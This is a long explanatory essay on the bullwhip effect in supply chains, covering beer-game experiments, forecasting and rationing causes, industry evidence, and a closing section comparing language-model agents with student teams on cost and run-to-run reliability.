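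The firm's targets determine the total overshoot. At 12,000 units a week, four weeks' sales come to 48,000 units instead of 40,000, and eight weeks of unfinished goods come to 96,000 instead of 80,000. To reach both targets, the firm has to start 24,000 more units than it ships. Managers can do this quickly or slowly, which changes the height of the peak but not the total. Once they have finished, the firm starts only 12,000 units a week, and its suppliers lose the extra orders.

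Production starts come down to that level smoothly, without a slump. The simulated firm closely tracks its supply line and corrects a gap in unfinished goods four times as fast as a gap in finished stock. Sterman concludes that amplification and lag are inevitable "no matter how smart the managers of the firm may be", but that oscillation isn't.

It is slightly too strong to call amplification inevitable, because managers may not want to rebuild their stock. Sterman's benchmark team in the beer game largely avoided amplification by letting its stock fall, but Sterman had set the team's stock target knowing that demand would rise. A firm that doesn't know how far demand might rise would have to carry a lot of spare stock all the time to do the same.

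### Forecasting from recent demand

Sterman's firm faced a real change in demand, but a firm that updates its forecast every week also amplifies random variation around a constant average. Chen, Drezner and colleagues calculate the size of this amplification in *The Bullwhip Effect*, building on their work in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000).

Their retailer follows an order-up-to rule: each week it orders enough to bring stock on hand plus supply line, minus backlog, up to a target. The rule counts the whole supply line, so neglecting it cannot be the cause of any amplification. The target is the expected demand during the delivery delay, calculated as the delay in weeks, L, times average weekly demand. The retailer estimates that average from the last p weeks of demand.

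Each week the retailer replaces what customers bought and adds any change in the target. The latest week enters the average and the oldest drops out, so the average moves by the difference between them divided by p, and the target moves by L times as much. This gives:

order = (1 + L/p) × latest demand − (L/p) × demand p weeks earlier

Suppose a retailer has a two-week delay and averages demand over ten weeks, and customers normally buy four cases a week. If they buy 14 cases one week, the average rises by one case and the target by two, so the retailer orders 16. Ten weeks later that week drops out of the average, the target falls by two, and the retailer orders only two cases, so the supplier receives a second unusual order from a single unusual week of demand.

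If each week's demand is independent of the others, the variance of orders follows directly:

order variance ÷ demand variance = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With a two-week delay (L = 2) and a ten-week average (p = 10), the ratio is 1.48. Doubling the delay to four weeks raises it to 2.12, while keeping the two-week delay but averaging over 20 weeks lowers it to 1.22. The formula is a lower bound, because many retailers also keep a safety stock and recalculate it from their recent forecast errors, which adds variance.

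The result also assumes that the supplier always delivers on time and that the retailer can return surplus goods for free. Free returns only matter in weeks when the rule gives a negative order, and Chen and colleagues report that the assumption made little difference in simulations.

A retailer who knew that average demand never changes would be wrong to keep updating the forecast. Without the updates, orders would equal demand. So one could call the moving average a mistake, although an understandable one, since real retailers don't know that average demand is constant.

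Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, show that orders can vary more than demand even when the retailer makes no mistake. Their retailer knows exactly how demand behaves and orders to minimise costs. Part of any week's deviation from average demand carries over into the next week, so the retailer is right to stock up after a busy week. If half of the deviation carries over and delivery takes two weeks, their equations give an order variance 2.6 times the variance of demand. Even if the goods arrive at once, the ratio is 1.75.

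### Four stages in a row

When four stages follow the moving-average rule, the result depends on what each of them forecasts from. The table gives the variance of each stage's orders as a multiple of the variance of customer demand, again with L = 2 and p = 10 at every stage:

| Stage | Everyone forecasts from customer demand | Each stage forecasts from incoming orders (lower bound) | Each stage forecasts from incoming orders (no safety stock) |
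|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Wholesaler | 2.12 | 2.19 | 2.31 |
| Distributor | 2.92 | 3.24 | 3.75 |
| Factory | 3.88 | 4.80 | 6.33 |

The first column adds up the delays of all the stages so far and puts the total into the formula. The second multiplies by 1.48 at every stage, which Chen and colleagues prove is a lower bound. The last column comes from applying the ordering rule four times in a row. Its values are higher because the retailer's orders are no longer independent from week to week. A high order now is followed by a low one ten weeks later, and the wholesaler's forecast exaggerates both.

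Sharing customer demand with every stage cuts the variance of the factory's orders from 6.3 to 3.9 times that of customer demand. The ratio stays above one because each stage still has to fill the orders it receives and adds its own changes of target to them.

### Could forecasting explain the beer game?

Lee and colleagues think sensible rules might be enough to cause amplification. They agree, from their own experience of the game, that players neglect the supply line. But players also know very little about customer demand, so they can reasonably treat a large order as a sign of more to come. This is the only one of their four rational causes that could operate in Sterman's experiment because, as Croson and Donohue point out, his version of the game rules out batching, price changes and rationing.

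The order-up-to rule can be tested on the customer demand that Sterman's players faced, which rose from four cases to eight. With the game's delays (four weeks, or three at the factory) and a six-week average, the highest orders placed by the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory are 11, 15, 23 and 32 cases. The real teams' highest orders averaged 15, 19, 27 and 32. The factory's highest order is only 18 cases with a ten-week average, but 60 with a four-week average. So a factory order of 32 cases doesn't show that anyone forgot anything.

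The timing fits much less well. The rule gives its largest order as soon as a stage sees the change, and an order takes at most two weeks to reach the next stage, so the factory's orders would peak by week 11. In the real games they peaked around week 20. Retailers, who could see customer demand, ordered most in week 16, when demand had been flat for 11 weeks and any six-week average would already have caught up.

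Forecasting also cannot explain the swings in Dogan and Sterman's games, where demand was constant and known. It probably explains some of the amplification in the original game, but not why players kept raising their orders for so long.

### Batching, price changes and rationing

Lee and colleagues find the other causes by asking when a sensible buyer's orders would exactly match demand. They give four conditions:

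- The buyer doesn't use past demand to forecast.
- The supplier can always deliver, after a fixed delay.
- Placing an order has no fixed cost.
- The price never changes.

If any one of these fails, a buyer may have good reason to order more variably than it sells.

Orders have fixed costs. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), an article for managers by Lee and colleagues, reports that Procter & Gamble spent between $35 and $75 processing each invoice. Transport is also cheaper by the full truckload. Many buyers therefore combine their needs into one order a week or month.

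When shops order in batches, the effect on the supplier depends on whether they all order at the same time. If 20 shops each sell an average of ten units a day, with a variance of ten, their total daily sales have a variance of 200. Suppose each shop reorders every five days. If four shops order each day, the supplier's incoming orders also have a daily variance of 200. If each shop's ordering day is random, the formulas of Lee and colleagues give a variance of 8,200. If all 20 order on Mondays, the variance is 160,200, because the supplier gets orders for about 1,000 units on Monday and none for the rest of the week. Orders average 200 units a day in every case.

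Ordering on the same day is common. Many assembly plants run their planning software once a month and send out orders at almost the same time, and some manufacturers receive more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week. Sales targets have a similar effect, since salespeople rush to close deals before the end of the quarter. The US Navy found that its recruiters signed up more people around the time of their own evaluations.

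Price changes give buyers a reason to stock up. If a supplier switches between a low price and a high one, a retailer does best to keep a separate stock target for each. In Lee and colleagues' example, the retailer restocks to 100 units when the price is low. When the price is high, it orders only if stock has fallen below 30, and then just enough to get back to 30. The supplier receives one large order followed by several periods with none, even though customers have been buying throughout.

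Suppliers often cause this themselves by offering discounts. In the grocery industry, by one estimate that Lee and colleagues cite, distributors bought ahead of their needs in 80% of their transactions with manufacturers. Bristol-Myers Squibb, a drug company, reported a quarterly sales increase of 5% when investors expected 13%. Its share price fell, and shareholders sued. The shortfall was reportedly due to the company's own deals in an earlier quarter, which had already filled distributors' warehouses.

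### Phantom orders

Rationing gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. Suppose every shop needs 100 units, but the manufacturer can supply only 50 per shop and divides its stock in proportion to orders. A shop that orders 200 while the others order 100 gets almost 100. If every shop orders 200, they all get 50 again, and the manufacturer receives orders for twice the real demand. Sterman calls the excess "phantom orders".

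Lee and colleagues prove that when identical retailers don't know how much the manufacturer will produce, and each chooses its best order given what the others are doing, they all order at least as much as they would if supply were unlimited, and usually more. They have no reason to exaggerate when supply is plentiful, so phantom orders raise the peaks without affecting quiet periods.

Hewlett-Packard had this problem when it rationed its LaserJet III printer. Orders surged, and its managers couldn't tell how many were genuine. When the rationing ended, many resellers cancelled orders. Lee and colleagues put HP's losses from surplus stock and unnecessary capacity in the millions of dollars. When customers feared shortages of memory chips in the 1980s, they placed the same order with several suppliers, bought from the first that could deliver and cancelled the other orders.

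Motorola couldn't meet demand for mobile phones at Christmas in 1992 and 1993, so distributors ordered far too many in late 1994. In January 1995 the company reported record earnings for the previous quarter. Its shares fell almost 10% once investors realised that the phones were sitting in dealers' stockrooms.

These cases show that buyers exaggerate their orders, but they don't show that the buyers are calculating. Sterman quotes a driver who joined a half-mile queue for petrol after Superstorm Sandy in 2012 with his tank three-quarters full. The driver told a reporter that he didn't know how long the shortage would last. That could be prudence or panic, and Sterman argues that the difference matters for policy. If drivers are calculating, limits on how much each person can buy should shorten the queue. If they are panicking, the limits may convince more people that the shortage is real.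 Sterman also reports experiments in which people hoarded and placed phantom orders even though the rules gave them no rational reason to.

Lee and colleagues reach the opposite practical conclusion to Sterman's early work. They argue that if sensible people produce the bullwhip effect, training them won't remove it, so firms should change the ordering arrangements instead. General Motors, for example, allocated scarce cars according to dealers' past sales, so a dealer gained nothing by ordering more than it needed. The two views are compatible, since a buyer can have a good reason to order extra and still forget what is already on its way.

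### How common is the bullwhip effect in industry?

Economists long expected production to vary less than sales, the opposite of amplification, because stock lets a factory produce at a steady rate while sales go up and down.

Cachon, Randall and Schmidt (2007), in *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested for amplification in monthly data on whole US industries by comparing the variance of the goods flowing into each industry with the variance of its sales. Wholesale industries amplified, but most retail and manufacturing industries didn't. Of 75 industries, 39 amplified in the raw data and 61 did after the researchers removed seasonal variation. Industries with strong seasons tend to smooth out swings in demand because they can prepare for predictable peaks, as a toy maker does by starting production well before Christmas.

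*Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) studied individual companies instead, using the quarterly accounts of more than 4,000 US firms from 1974 to 2008. About 65% of the firms amplified. On average, the variance of a firm's orders was 15.8% higher than that of its demand, though the median was 6.7%. Wholesalers averaged 18% and manufacturers 20%, while retailers as a group didn't amplify.

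Adding firms together seems to explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. In an industry total, one firm's surprise often cancels out another's, but seasonal swings such as Christmas affect all the firms at once. The total therefore gives more weight to seasonal swings, which firms smooth. When Bray and Mendelson combined the firms in their sample into broader and broader industries, the average amplification fell from 15.8% to slightly below zero.

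The 15.8% average is far below the 48% in the moving-average example, and further still below the increases in the beer game. This may be partly because the game charges players for stock and backlog but not for changing their orders. A real factory that doubles its output one month and halves it the next pays for overtime and idle machines. In Bray and Mendelson's model of a firm, which includes both kinds of cost, amplifying is cheapest when having the wrong amount of stock is expensive compared with changing production, and smoothing is cheapest when the reverse is true. A firm that amplifies may therefore be managing its own costs well, though its suppliers have to cope with the result.

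The accounts are also a crude measure of demand and orders. Bray and Mendelson had to use the cost of goods sold as a stand-in for demand and infer orders from changes in inventory. Quarterly figures could hide swings that last only a few weeks, although they checked and found no sign that this biased the results.

*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* found much stronger amplification, estimating that variance grows by 90% from one stage to the next. It used companies' disclosures about their major customers to link 5,494 US buyers and suppliers between 1976 and 2009. Suppliers that depend on one large customer may be unusual, so this figure may not apply to the whole economy. The gap between the estimates matters in a long chain because the increases compound. Over four stages, growth of 15.8% a stage multiplies variance by 1.8, while growth of 90% multiplies it by 13.

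Bray and Mendelson found that amplification fell by about a third after 1995. Better information technology may have contributed, but many other things changed over those years. They also found that about 30% of the amplification came from changes in demand that firms could see more than nine months ahead, so managers reacting to last week's orders, as in the beer game, can't explain all of it. Studies like this measure how much firms amplify, but they can't separate a sensible response to a forecast from a failure to account for orders already placed but not yet received.

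### When the output comes back round

In the moving-average example, each stage multiplies the variance once, so four stages increase it by a factor of about six. That increase is large, but it stops at the last stage. If the last stage's output feeds back into the first, the multiplication can continue indefinitely.

In a simple example from 2011, two Amazon booksellers used programs to set their prices for a biology book based on each other's price. One charged about 0.998 times its rival's price, to be slightly cheaper, and the other charged about 1.27 times its rival's. Michael Eisen, a biologist who followed the prices as they rose, guessed that the second seller didn't own a copy and needed a margin because it would have to buy the first seller's copy to fill an order. Each rule makes sense if the other seller's price stays fixed, but together they raised the price above $23 million.

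The loop gain is the factor by which a change has grown or shrunk when it returns to its starting point. Here it was 1.27 × 0.998, or about 1.267, so every full round of updates raised both prices by nearly 27%. A price that starts at $100 and grows at this rate passes $23 million after 53 rounds. Prices could rise this far without either program malfunctioning, and neither rule set a maximum price.

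Disturbances die away when the loop gain is below 1. If the second seller had charged $30 plus half of its rival's price, the loop gain would have been about 0.5 and both prices would have settled near $60. A later $8 increase would have shrunk to about $4 after one round, $2 after two and $1 after three.

The bookseller that set its price at 0.998 times its rival's could not have found the problem by inspecting its own rule. That rule alone slightly lowers prices, but the loop gain depends on both sellers' rules. For the same reason, a player's ordering rule in the beer game can be stable with a reliable supplier and unstable with one that runs out of stock when the player orders more.

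The loops in a supply chain also differ from the booksellers' because a larger order eventually reduces the shortage that prompted it. A correction that is too strong and too late therefore makes stock swing up and down, as it did for the player who ordered the same 12 cases three times.

Phantom orders, however, can keep growing, much as the book prices did. Suppose that buyers need 1,000 units a week, the supplier can make 500, and buyers scale up their orders according to the share they received last time. They order 1,000 and get half, so they order 2,000 and get a quarter, so they order 4,000. The loop gain is need divided by supply, which is 2. If the supplier now expands to 1,250 units a week, the gain falls to 0.8 and orders drop from 4,000 back to 1,000 within seven weeks, although buyers needed 1,000 units a week throughout.

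## Do people do better with more information, known demand or predictable partners?

Players in Sterman's experiment didn't know how customer demand would behave and couldn't be sure what their teammates would order, which were good excuses for ordering badly. Later researchers removed these uncertainties one at a time. Orders usually became steadier, but most players still gave too little weight to their supply lines, even after experimenters had told them the best ordering rule.

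### When everyone knows how demand behaves

In the first of their two experiments, Croson and Donohue had 11 teams of business students at the University of Minnesota play 48 weeks of the game on networked computers. The experimenters told everyone that customers would buy between zero and eight cases a week, with each number equally likely, and left this on the board throughout. The rules already excluded batching, price changes and rationing. Since players didn't need to estimate demand either, they had no rational reason to amplify orders, and the best policy was to pass on each incoming order unchanged.

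Orders still became more variable up the chain. In 27 of the 33 links between neighboring stages, the supplier's orders varied more than its customer's. All 44 players gave less weight to beer on order than to beer in stock. The average weights imply a β of about 0.13, so a typical player counted roughly one case in eight of the supply line.

### When everyone can see all the stock

A player who can't see the supplier's stockroom doesn't know why a delivery is late. Croson and Donohue's survey *Experimental Economics and Supply-Chain Management* (2002) had suggested that sharing stock and sales data might correct the neglect of the supply line. Their second experiment tested half of this suggestion. Another 11 teams faced the same weekly demand, but each player's screen also showed the stock or backlog of all four stages. The table gives the average variance of orders in the two experiments:

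| | Own stock shown | All stocks shown | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.7 | 10.1 | 6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.6 | 17.0 | 9% |
| Distributor | 47.8 | 23.2 | 52% |
| Factory | 58.0 | 36.4 | 37% |

Almost all the improvement came at the distributor and factory. Croson and Donohue think these players used the display to see large orders coming. A distributor who watches the retailer run out of beer has several weeks' warning. Retailers and wholesalers could have used the display to see that their suppliers were short, but their orders hardly became steadier. The display therefore helped some players cope with their teammates' mistakes, but 42 of the 44 still made the mistake of giving the supply line less weight than their stock. The implied β was 0.15, almost the same as before.

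The size of the improvement is uncertain. The distributor's variance of 47.8 doesn't fit the ratios between stages that Croson and Donohue give elsewhere in the paper, which imply about 39. If 39 is right, the distributor's variance fell by 41%. They also report a two-tailed p-value of 0.028 for the overall reduction, but their test statistic (z = 1.92) gives about 0.055. The test also treats the 44 players as independent, although one player's orders affect the rest of the team.

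More data can also do harm. Steckel, Gupta and Banerji (2004), in *Supply Chain Decision Making*, varied the length of the ordering and delivery cycle, the pattern of demand, and whether players could see retail sales. Shorter cycles helped, but seeing retail sales helped only under some patterns of demand. When sales kept changing, as in an S-shaped rise in demand, the sales figures could distract upstream players from more useful information.

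### When demand never changes

Players who know the range of demand still can't predict how much customers will order each week. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014) removed this uncertainty by fixing customer demand at four cases a week for all 48 weeks. They announced this to the players, kept the figure on every screen, and gave a quiz to check that everyone understood. They recruited 160 students, almost all undergraduates, for four experiments of 40 players each.

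The chain started in balance, with four cases at every step and no stock in any stockroom. Players did not need stock, because nothing outside the team could go wrong. If every player had ordered four cases every week, the team's cost would have been zero.

In the baseline experiment, no team kept its orders close to four cases a week. The researchers set aside two extreme teams. Among the rest, the median team cost was $9,151 and the factory's highest weekly order averaged 215 cases, although customers bought only four a week. The median cost was more than four times the average in Sterman's original experiment, where demand did change. The comparison is rough, because these games ran about 12 weeks longer and started without the usual 12 cases of stock, but the players clearly did badly even though they were certain about demand.

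The median β, the weight players gave to the supply line, was 0.08, and for 30% of the players the best estimate was zero. Players also adjusted faster than in most earlier experiments, ordering about half of a shortfall each week (a median α of 0.47). This is dangerous when players mostly ignore orders already placed, because they can order repeatedly for the same shortfall.

### Doubts about teammates

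When demand was constant and everyone knew it, the remaining uncertainty was about the other players. Several players wrote afterwards that they knew ordering four cases a week would minimise costs but didn't believe their teammates understood this or would stick to it. One retailer aimed for a stock of four in case something went wrong further up the supply chain. A factory player complained that teammates' orders "would jump from 6 to 200 and back to 4".

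Croson and colleagues call this problem coordination risk. It arises when a result depends on several people's decisions and none of them can be sure what rule the others follow. They divide it into two parts. First, players may not know the best rule, or may not know that the others know it. Second, even if everyone knows the rule, a player may not trust the others to apply it correctly. Players can have these doubts without suspecting bad intentions, since the whole team shares the same costs.

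Building a reserve is a sensible precaution, but it can start the trouble. A player who begins with no stock can build one only by ordering more than four cases. The supplier has no stock either, so the extra order puts it into backlog. The supplier then has evidence that its customer is unpredictable and a reason to want its own reserve.

In the second experiment, the experimenters read the best rule aloud and gave it to every player in writing. Under this order-up-to rule, players add their stock to all their outstanding orders (the supply line) each week, then order just enough to bring the total to 16 cases, or 12 at the factory.

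The announcement reduced the typical standard deviation of orders from 15.7 cases to 5.4, and the median team cost by 63%, to $3,396. But the median β rose only from 0.08 to 0.10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 83% of the links, orders still became more variable from one stage to the next.

### One person among three computers

In the third experiment, each person had three computer partners that followed the announced rule. Ten people played each of the four roles (retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory). The experimenters told them the rule and that the computers would follow it. Anything unexpected in these games therefore had to start with the person.

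Nine of the 40 ordered four cases every week, which is perfect play. But about seven in ten deviated from four, by an average of 3.9 cases, before anything in the chain had changed. Among those who didn't play perfectly, the median β was 0.14, and almost all gave the supply line significantly less than full weight, although they had the right rule in front of them and partners who were certain to follow it.

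Their orders were still fairly steady, with a median standard deviation of 1.7 cases. It would be misleading to compare this with the 15.7 of the baseline teams, because most of those players had to cope with wild orders from other people. Croson and colleagues instead use the retailers in the earlier experiments, who also received exactly four cases' worth of orders every week:

| | Median standard deviation of orders | Median cost |
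|---|---|---|
| Retailers, human partners, no rule announced | 3.9 | $336 |
| Retailers, human partners, rule announced | 2.5 | $122 |
| People in any position, computer partners, rule announced | 1.7 | $47 |

People with computer partners did significantly better than the baseline retailers. They also did better than the retailers who knew the rule, but the difference in standard deviation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43), and the difference in cost was significant only at the 10% level. So the experiment gives clear evidence that the rule and computer partners together help, but much weaker evidence that replacing the human partners helps people who already know the rule. The average cost with computer partners was $147, three times the median, so a minority did much worse than the typical player.

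The computers were slow to fill extra orders even when they followed their rule. Suppose the retailer orders one extra case. The wholesaler has no spare beer, so it passes the extra order to the distributor, which passes it to the factory. The extra case takes 15 weeks to reach the retailer, compared with four if the wholesaler had it in stock. A wholesaler would wait 11 weeks, a distributor seven and a factory three. Meanwhile, every computer in between has a backlog. A retailer who forgets about the case on order has many chances to order it again, and may conclude that the wholesaler is unreliable even though it is following the rule perfectly.

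These players had unusually good partners, though. All three followed the same simple rule, which the player knew. Croson and colleagues suggest testing how people respond to computers that follow worse rules, including rules fitted to how humans play. In such a chain, the player would also have to cope with disturbances from the computers.

### A reserve of beer

Firms can't usually replace their trading partners with perfectly predictable ones, so the fourth experiment tested a remedy that keeps the same partners. It repeated the baseline, without announcing the rule, but every stage started with 12 cases in stock. Croson and colleagues call such a reserve coordination stock. It protects a firm against the decisions of others in the chain, rather than against changes in customer demand or breakdowns, as ordinary safety stock does.

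The typical standard deviation of orders fell from 15.7 cases to 3.8, and the median team cost fell by 79%, to $1,890. A team that kept the reserve for the whole game by ordering four cases every week would have paid $1,152 to store it, far less than the baseline teams lost through swings in their orders.

A reserve lets a stage fill a slightly larger order on time, so its customer has no late delivery to worry about. It may also help players react more calmly. The median α was 0.26, compared with 0.47 in the baseline, although the difference was only marginally significant. Croson and colleagues compare the players to drivers, who can ease off the accelerator when the car in front slows if they have left a gap, but have to brake hard if they are following too closely.

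Three of the ten teams with the reserve were so erratic that the researchers left them out of the main results, along with two of the baseline teams. They excluded none of the ten teams that had heard the rule. With all teams included, the median cost is still slightly lower with the reserve than with the announced rule ($2,840 against $3,396), but the average cost is about three times as high ($14,101 against $4,562). The reserve helps a typical team absorb small mistakes, while knowing the rule seems to protect better against an erratic player. With ten teams in each experiment, though, one or two players can determine the result.

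The traditional game also opens with a stock of twelve cases, but teams' orders still swing widely after customer demand doubles. The reserve worked here when players caused the only disturbances. A firm with perishable or custom-made goods may find that the reserve costs more than it saves.

### Why orders became steadier

The treatments could have worked in three ways. Players might have counted more of the supply line, made fewer unprovoked changes to their orders, or reacted less strongly to shortages. Croson and colleagues looked at all three:

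| | Baseline | Rule announced | Rule and computer partners | 12 cases in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median supply-line weight β | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Players who changed their orders unprovoked | 72% | 75% | 69% | – |
| Median adjustment rate α | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

None of the increases in β is statistically significant, and even at the highest value people ignored three quarters of the supply line. Unprovoked changes were about equally common in all three experiments where the researchers report them. Only the adjustment rate fell substantially, and a lower rate makes ignoring the supply line less harmful. The evidence for this drop is only suggestive, with p-values between 0.067 and 0.12.

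The players probably reacted less strongly because a shortage looked less alarming, not to compensate for their own forgetfulness. If they had been compensating, those with the lowest β should have had the lowest α, but the two settings were almost unrelated across players.

A lower α explains only part of the improvement. Croson and colleagues simulated a team in which everyone had the median settings of the baseline players. Reducing α to its value after the announcement cut the simulated cost by 19%, from $1,650 to $1,332, while the real teams' median cost fell by 63%. The simulated baseline team also cost less than a fifth as much as the real one, so the median settings evidently leave out much of what went wrong. One likely reason is that a median does not reflect the most aggressive players, any one of whom can disrupt a whole team.

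It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from reducing coordination risk. The public announcement taught each player the rule and also told them that their teammates knew it. None of the four experiments separated these effects by giving players the rule privately. The unprovoked orders are also hard to explain with the theory. If people over-order because they distrust their teammates, they should stop when computers replace the teammates, but most didn't. Croson and colleagues speculate that the situation triggers an unconscious fear of unreliable partners even in people who know they are playing with computers. Simpler explanations, such as misunderstanding the rule or getting bored with ordering four cases, would also fit the results.

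### Hoarding when beer is unlimited

Some players ordered far more than a modest reserve required. In the most extreme baseline team, the retailer never ordered more than 36 cases in a week, but the wholesaler's orders reached 30,000 cases and the distributor's 20,000. Sterman's *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper* reports that 22% of players in a study with constant, known demand placed orders more than 25 times that demand, or over 100 cases in a week.

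Sterman and Dogan (2015), in *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, used a beer game experiment to look for hoarding that competition can't explain. Shops that compete for scarce goods can gain by exaggerating their orders, but these players couldn't, because each stage had only one customer and one supplier, and the factory could brew any amount.

Sterman's original rule can't represent hoarding well because each player's target stays fixed. The extended rule lets players raise their targets when they receive large orders or when deliveries slow down. A player who expects orders of four cases a week and a four-week wait wants 16 cases on order. If incoming orders rise to 12 cases a week and the wait seems to have doubled, the target becomes 96. The player orders the difference, which lengthens the supplier's backlog and therefore the wait, so the target rises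 again.

Croson and colleagues report that for about 80% of their players, this rule explained orders no better than a fixed target did. For the other 20% it fitted much better, especially for those with the largest orders. For the wholesaler and distributor in the extreme team, the original rule explained less than 5% of the variance in orders and the extended rule explained more than 70%. In their earlier analysis of games with constant demand, Dogan and Sterman had found no overall improvement from more sophisticated rules, which makes sense if only a minority of players hoard.

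Hoarding therefore doesn't explain why most players failed to count the supply line. The hoarders are also harder to call irrational than the experiment's design suggests. A team that behaved sensibly could gain nothing by hoarding, but players who received an enormous order had to fill it or pay for the backlog. The distributor who ordered 20,000 cases may have been trying to supply a wholesaler who wanted 30,000. The wholesaler's order can't be excused in the same way, because its own customer never asked for more than 36.

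Sterman and Dogan suggest that large orders, backlogs and late deliveries cause stress, which triggers an impulse to hoard. They present this explanation as speculation and support it with psychiatric and neurological research on other situations. The fitted rule shows that some players' targets rose when deliveries slowed, but this could result from panic or from a calculation that gives too much weight to the latest orders.

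### Students and managers

Most of these experiments used students, who don't manage stock for a living. Croson and Donohue repeated their first experiment less formally with members of a professional association of logistics managers in Minnesota. They dropped one of the five teams because its distributor and factory had colluded, though that team still had the worst result.

The four remaining teams did better than the students. Their factories' orders had about 2.3 times the variance of their retailers' orders, compared with 5.4 times for the students. But many of the managers already knew the game and were there to learn how to run it at their own firms, so their smaller swings may reflect experience with the game as much as experience at work. Fifteen of the 16 managers still gave too little weight to the supply line, and their average weights imply a β of about 0.09, slightly lower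 than the students'.

Sterman has taught the game to students and experienced managers for decades, and says that both produce wild swings. The ranch managers in Turner and colleagues' data did no better than typical players. Croson and colleagues point out that experience could make matters worse, because a manager who has lived through shortages may have learned that suppliers are unreliable and may start building a reserve sooner.

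### Practice, training and talk

Practice with the game itself looks more promising. Fu and Gonzalez, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, found in two experiments that players improved significantly with repeated play. They present this as evidence against the view that people lack the mental capacity to manage such systems. It does count against the strongest version of that view. But teams studied by Croson and colleagues cut their costs by more than half with almost no change in β, so practiced players may still neglect their supply lines.

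*Learning, communication, and the bullwhip effect* (Wu and Katok, 2005) compared different combinations of training and communication. Orders became significantly steadier when players first gained hands-on experience and then worked out a strategy together. Training could improve individual players' understanding of the chain, but the team's performance didn't improve unless the players could also talk to each other.

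## Do AI agents play the game better than people, and how reliably?

Computer programs were good at the beer game long before language models tried it. In *Computers Play the Beer Game*, Kimbrough, Wu and Zhong (2002) gave each stage a rule that adds a fixed amount to the incoming order, and used a genetic algorithm to find good amounts. The algorithm tried many sets of rules, kept those with the lowest team cost, recombined them with random changes and repeated the process. When demand was predictable, it found the best policy known, which is to pass every order on unchanged, and the bullwhip effect disappeared. The evolved rules also beat teams of business students. But the algorithm could replay the game as often as it needed and was scored on the whole team's cost, while people usually play once.

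In *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues (2022) trained a deep Q-network to play one stage with three partners it couldn't control. A deep Q-network is a neural network that learns by trial and error to estimate the future cost of each possible order. When its partners followed an order-up-to rule, its orders were close to the best possible. When they followed a rule modelled on human players, it did much better than an order-up-to rule would have done in the same position. This fits Edali and Yasarcan's finding that the textbook settings aren't the best for a player whose partners order badly.

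Both programs needed a lot of practice at the game, but a large language model (LLM) can play without any. Its developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it then takes instructions in ordinary language. A firm could put one in charge of ordering by describing the job to it.

### Four language models run a supply chain

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an LLM agent at each of the four stages. Every week, each agent receives a written prompt that states its role, the costs, the delays, its current stock and backlog, and the order it has just received. It replies with the number of cases to order. All four agents use the same model, and in the basic version they can't share information. Customers buy four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week after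 that, as in Sterman's experiment.

For comparison, the researchers used 12 groups of students at Georgia Tech, more than 100 people in all, who had played the game in class in 2024 and 2025. The table gives the average cost of a 20-week game when the agents had no help beyond the basic prompt:

| | Average cost | Compared with students |
|---|---|---|
| Students | $3,207 | – |
| Qwen-3 4B | $728 | 77% lower |
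| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | 35% lower |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | 33% lower |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | 121% higher |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $11,743 | 266% higher |

The top three models date from 2025 and the bottom two from 2024. The best result came from a very small model, though there is some doubt about which one. Long and colleagues credit Qwen-3 4B, which has four billion adjustable values, in their text, but their detailed results label the same figure "Qwen2.5 3B Instruct", an older model. The finding doesn't depend on that label, because their separate 25-week runs, which they also attribute to Qwen-3 4B, put it about 75% below the students.

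With a spending limit and data on customer demand, the best AI setup had costs 80% lower than the students'. The team's earlier article for managers, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, reported a largest saving of 67%, with Llama 4 Maverick.

Long and colleagues think the newer models do better because they can reason, meaning that they break a problem into steps before answering. In their earlier article, they report that these models often followed an order-up-to rule, while older models often failed to give a coherent reason for their orders. This explanation is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, including their training text. Reasoning also wasn't enough by itself, since DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model, failed to give its order in the required format in more than a quarter of cases.

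The models may also have an advantage over a first-time player. The prompt identifies the game as the Beer Distribution Game, and a model might recognise the situation from its training text, since textbooks and websites have described the game, its jump in demand and the usual remedy for decades. Recognition can't be the whole explanation, because the older models were probably trained on much of the same material and still did badly. A test with an unfamiliar story and a new pattern of demand would better show how much recognition helps.

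### Which students did the agents beat?

The students' average cost of $3,207 is misleading because a few teams did very badly. The median team's cost was $1,735. GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick did better than the student average but worse than the median team. Seven of the 11 teams that Long and colleagues included had lower costs than GPT-5 mini's average. Qwen-3 4B did better than all but one of the student teams.

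The researchers left out a twelfth team, which had a cost of $208,920. Leaving it out is reasonable, because that one team would distort the average. Including it would raise the students' average to about $20,350 and make even the oldest models appear to beat people comfortably, but it would hardly change the median.

The 25-week games show the same pattern. Long and colleagues report an average cost of $6,739 for the students, although the six teams they list average $6,239. Four of the six did better than GPT-5 mini's average of $3,927. The best team's costs were $1,582.50, almost the same as Qwen-3 4B's average of $1,585. A seventh team's costs rose from $6,258.50 by week 20 to $79,878.50 by week 25, and the researchers excluded it from the 25-week comparison only.

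The strongest claim these data support is that one model played about as well as the best student teams. The other two newer models mainly avoided the disasters that pull up the human average, which is valuable but not the same as playing better than most people.

### The same game, 30 times

An agent that does well on average can still do badly on a particular occasion. Long and colleagues ran each chain 30 times for 25 weeks, with the same demand, rules and prompts every time:

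| | Average cost | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $406 | 26% | $2,847 |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $1,772 | 45% | $8,644 |
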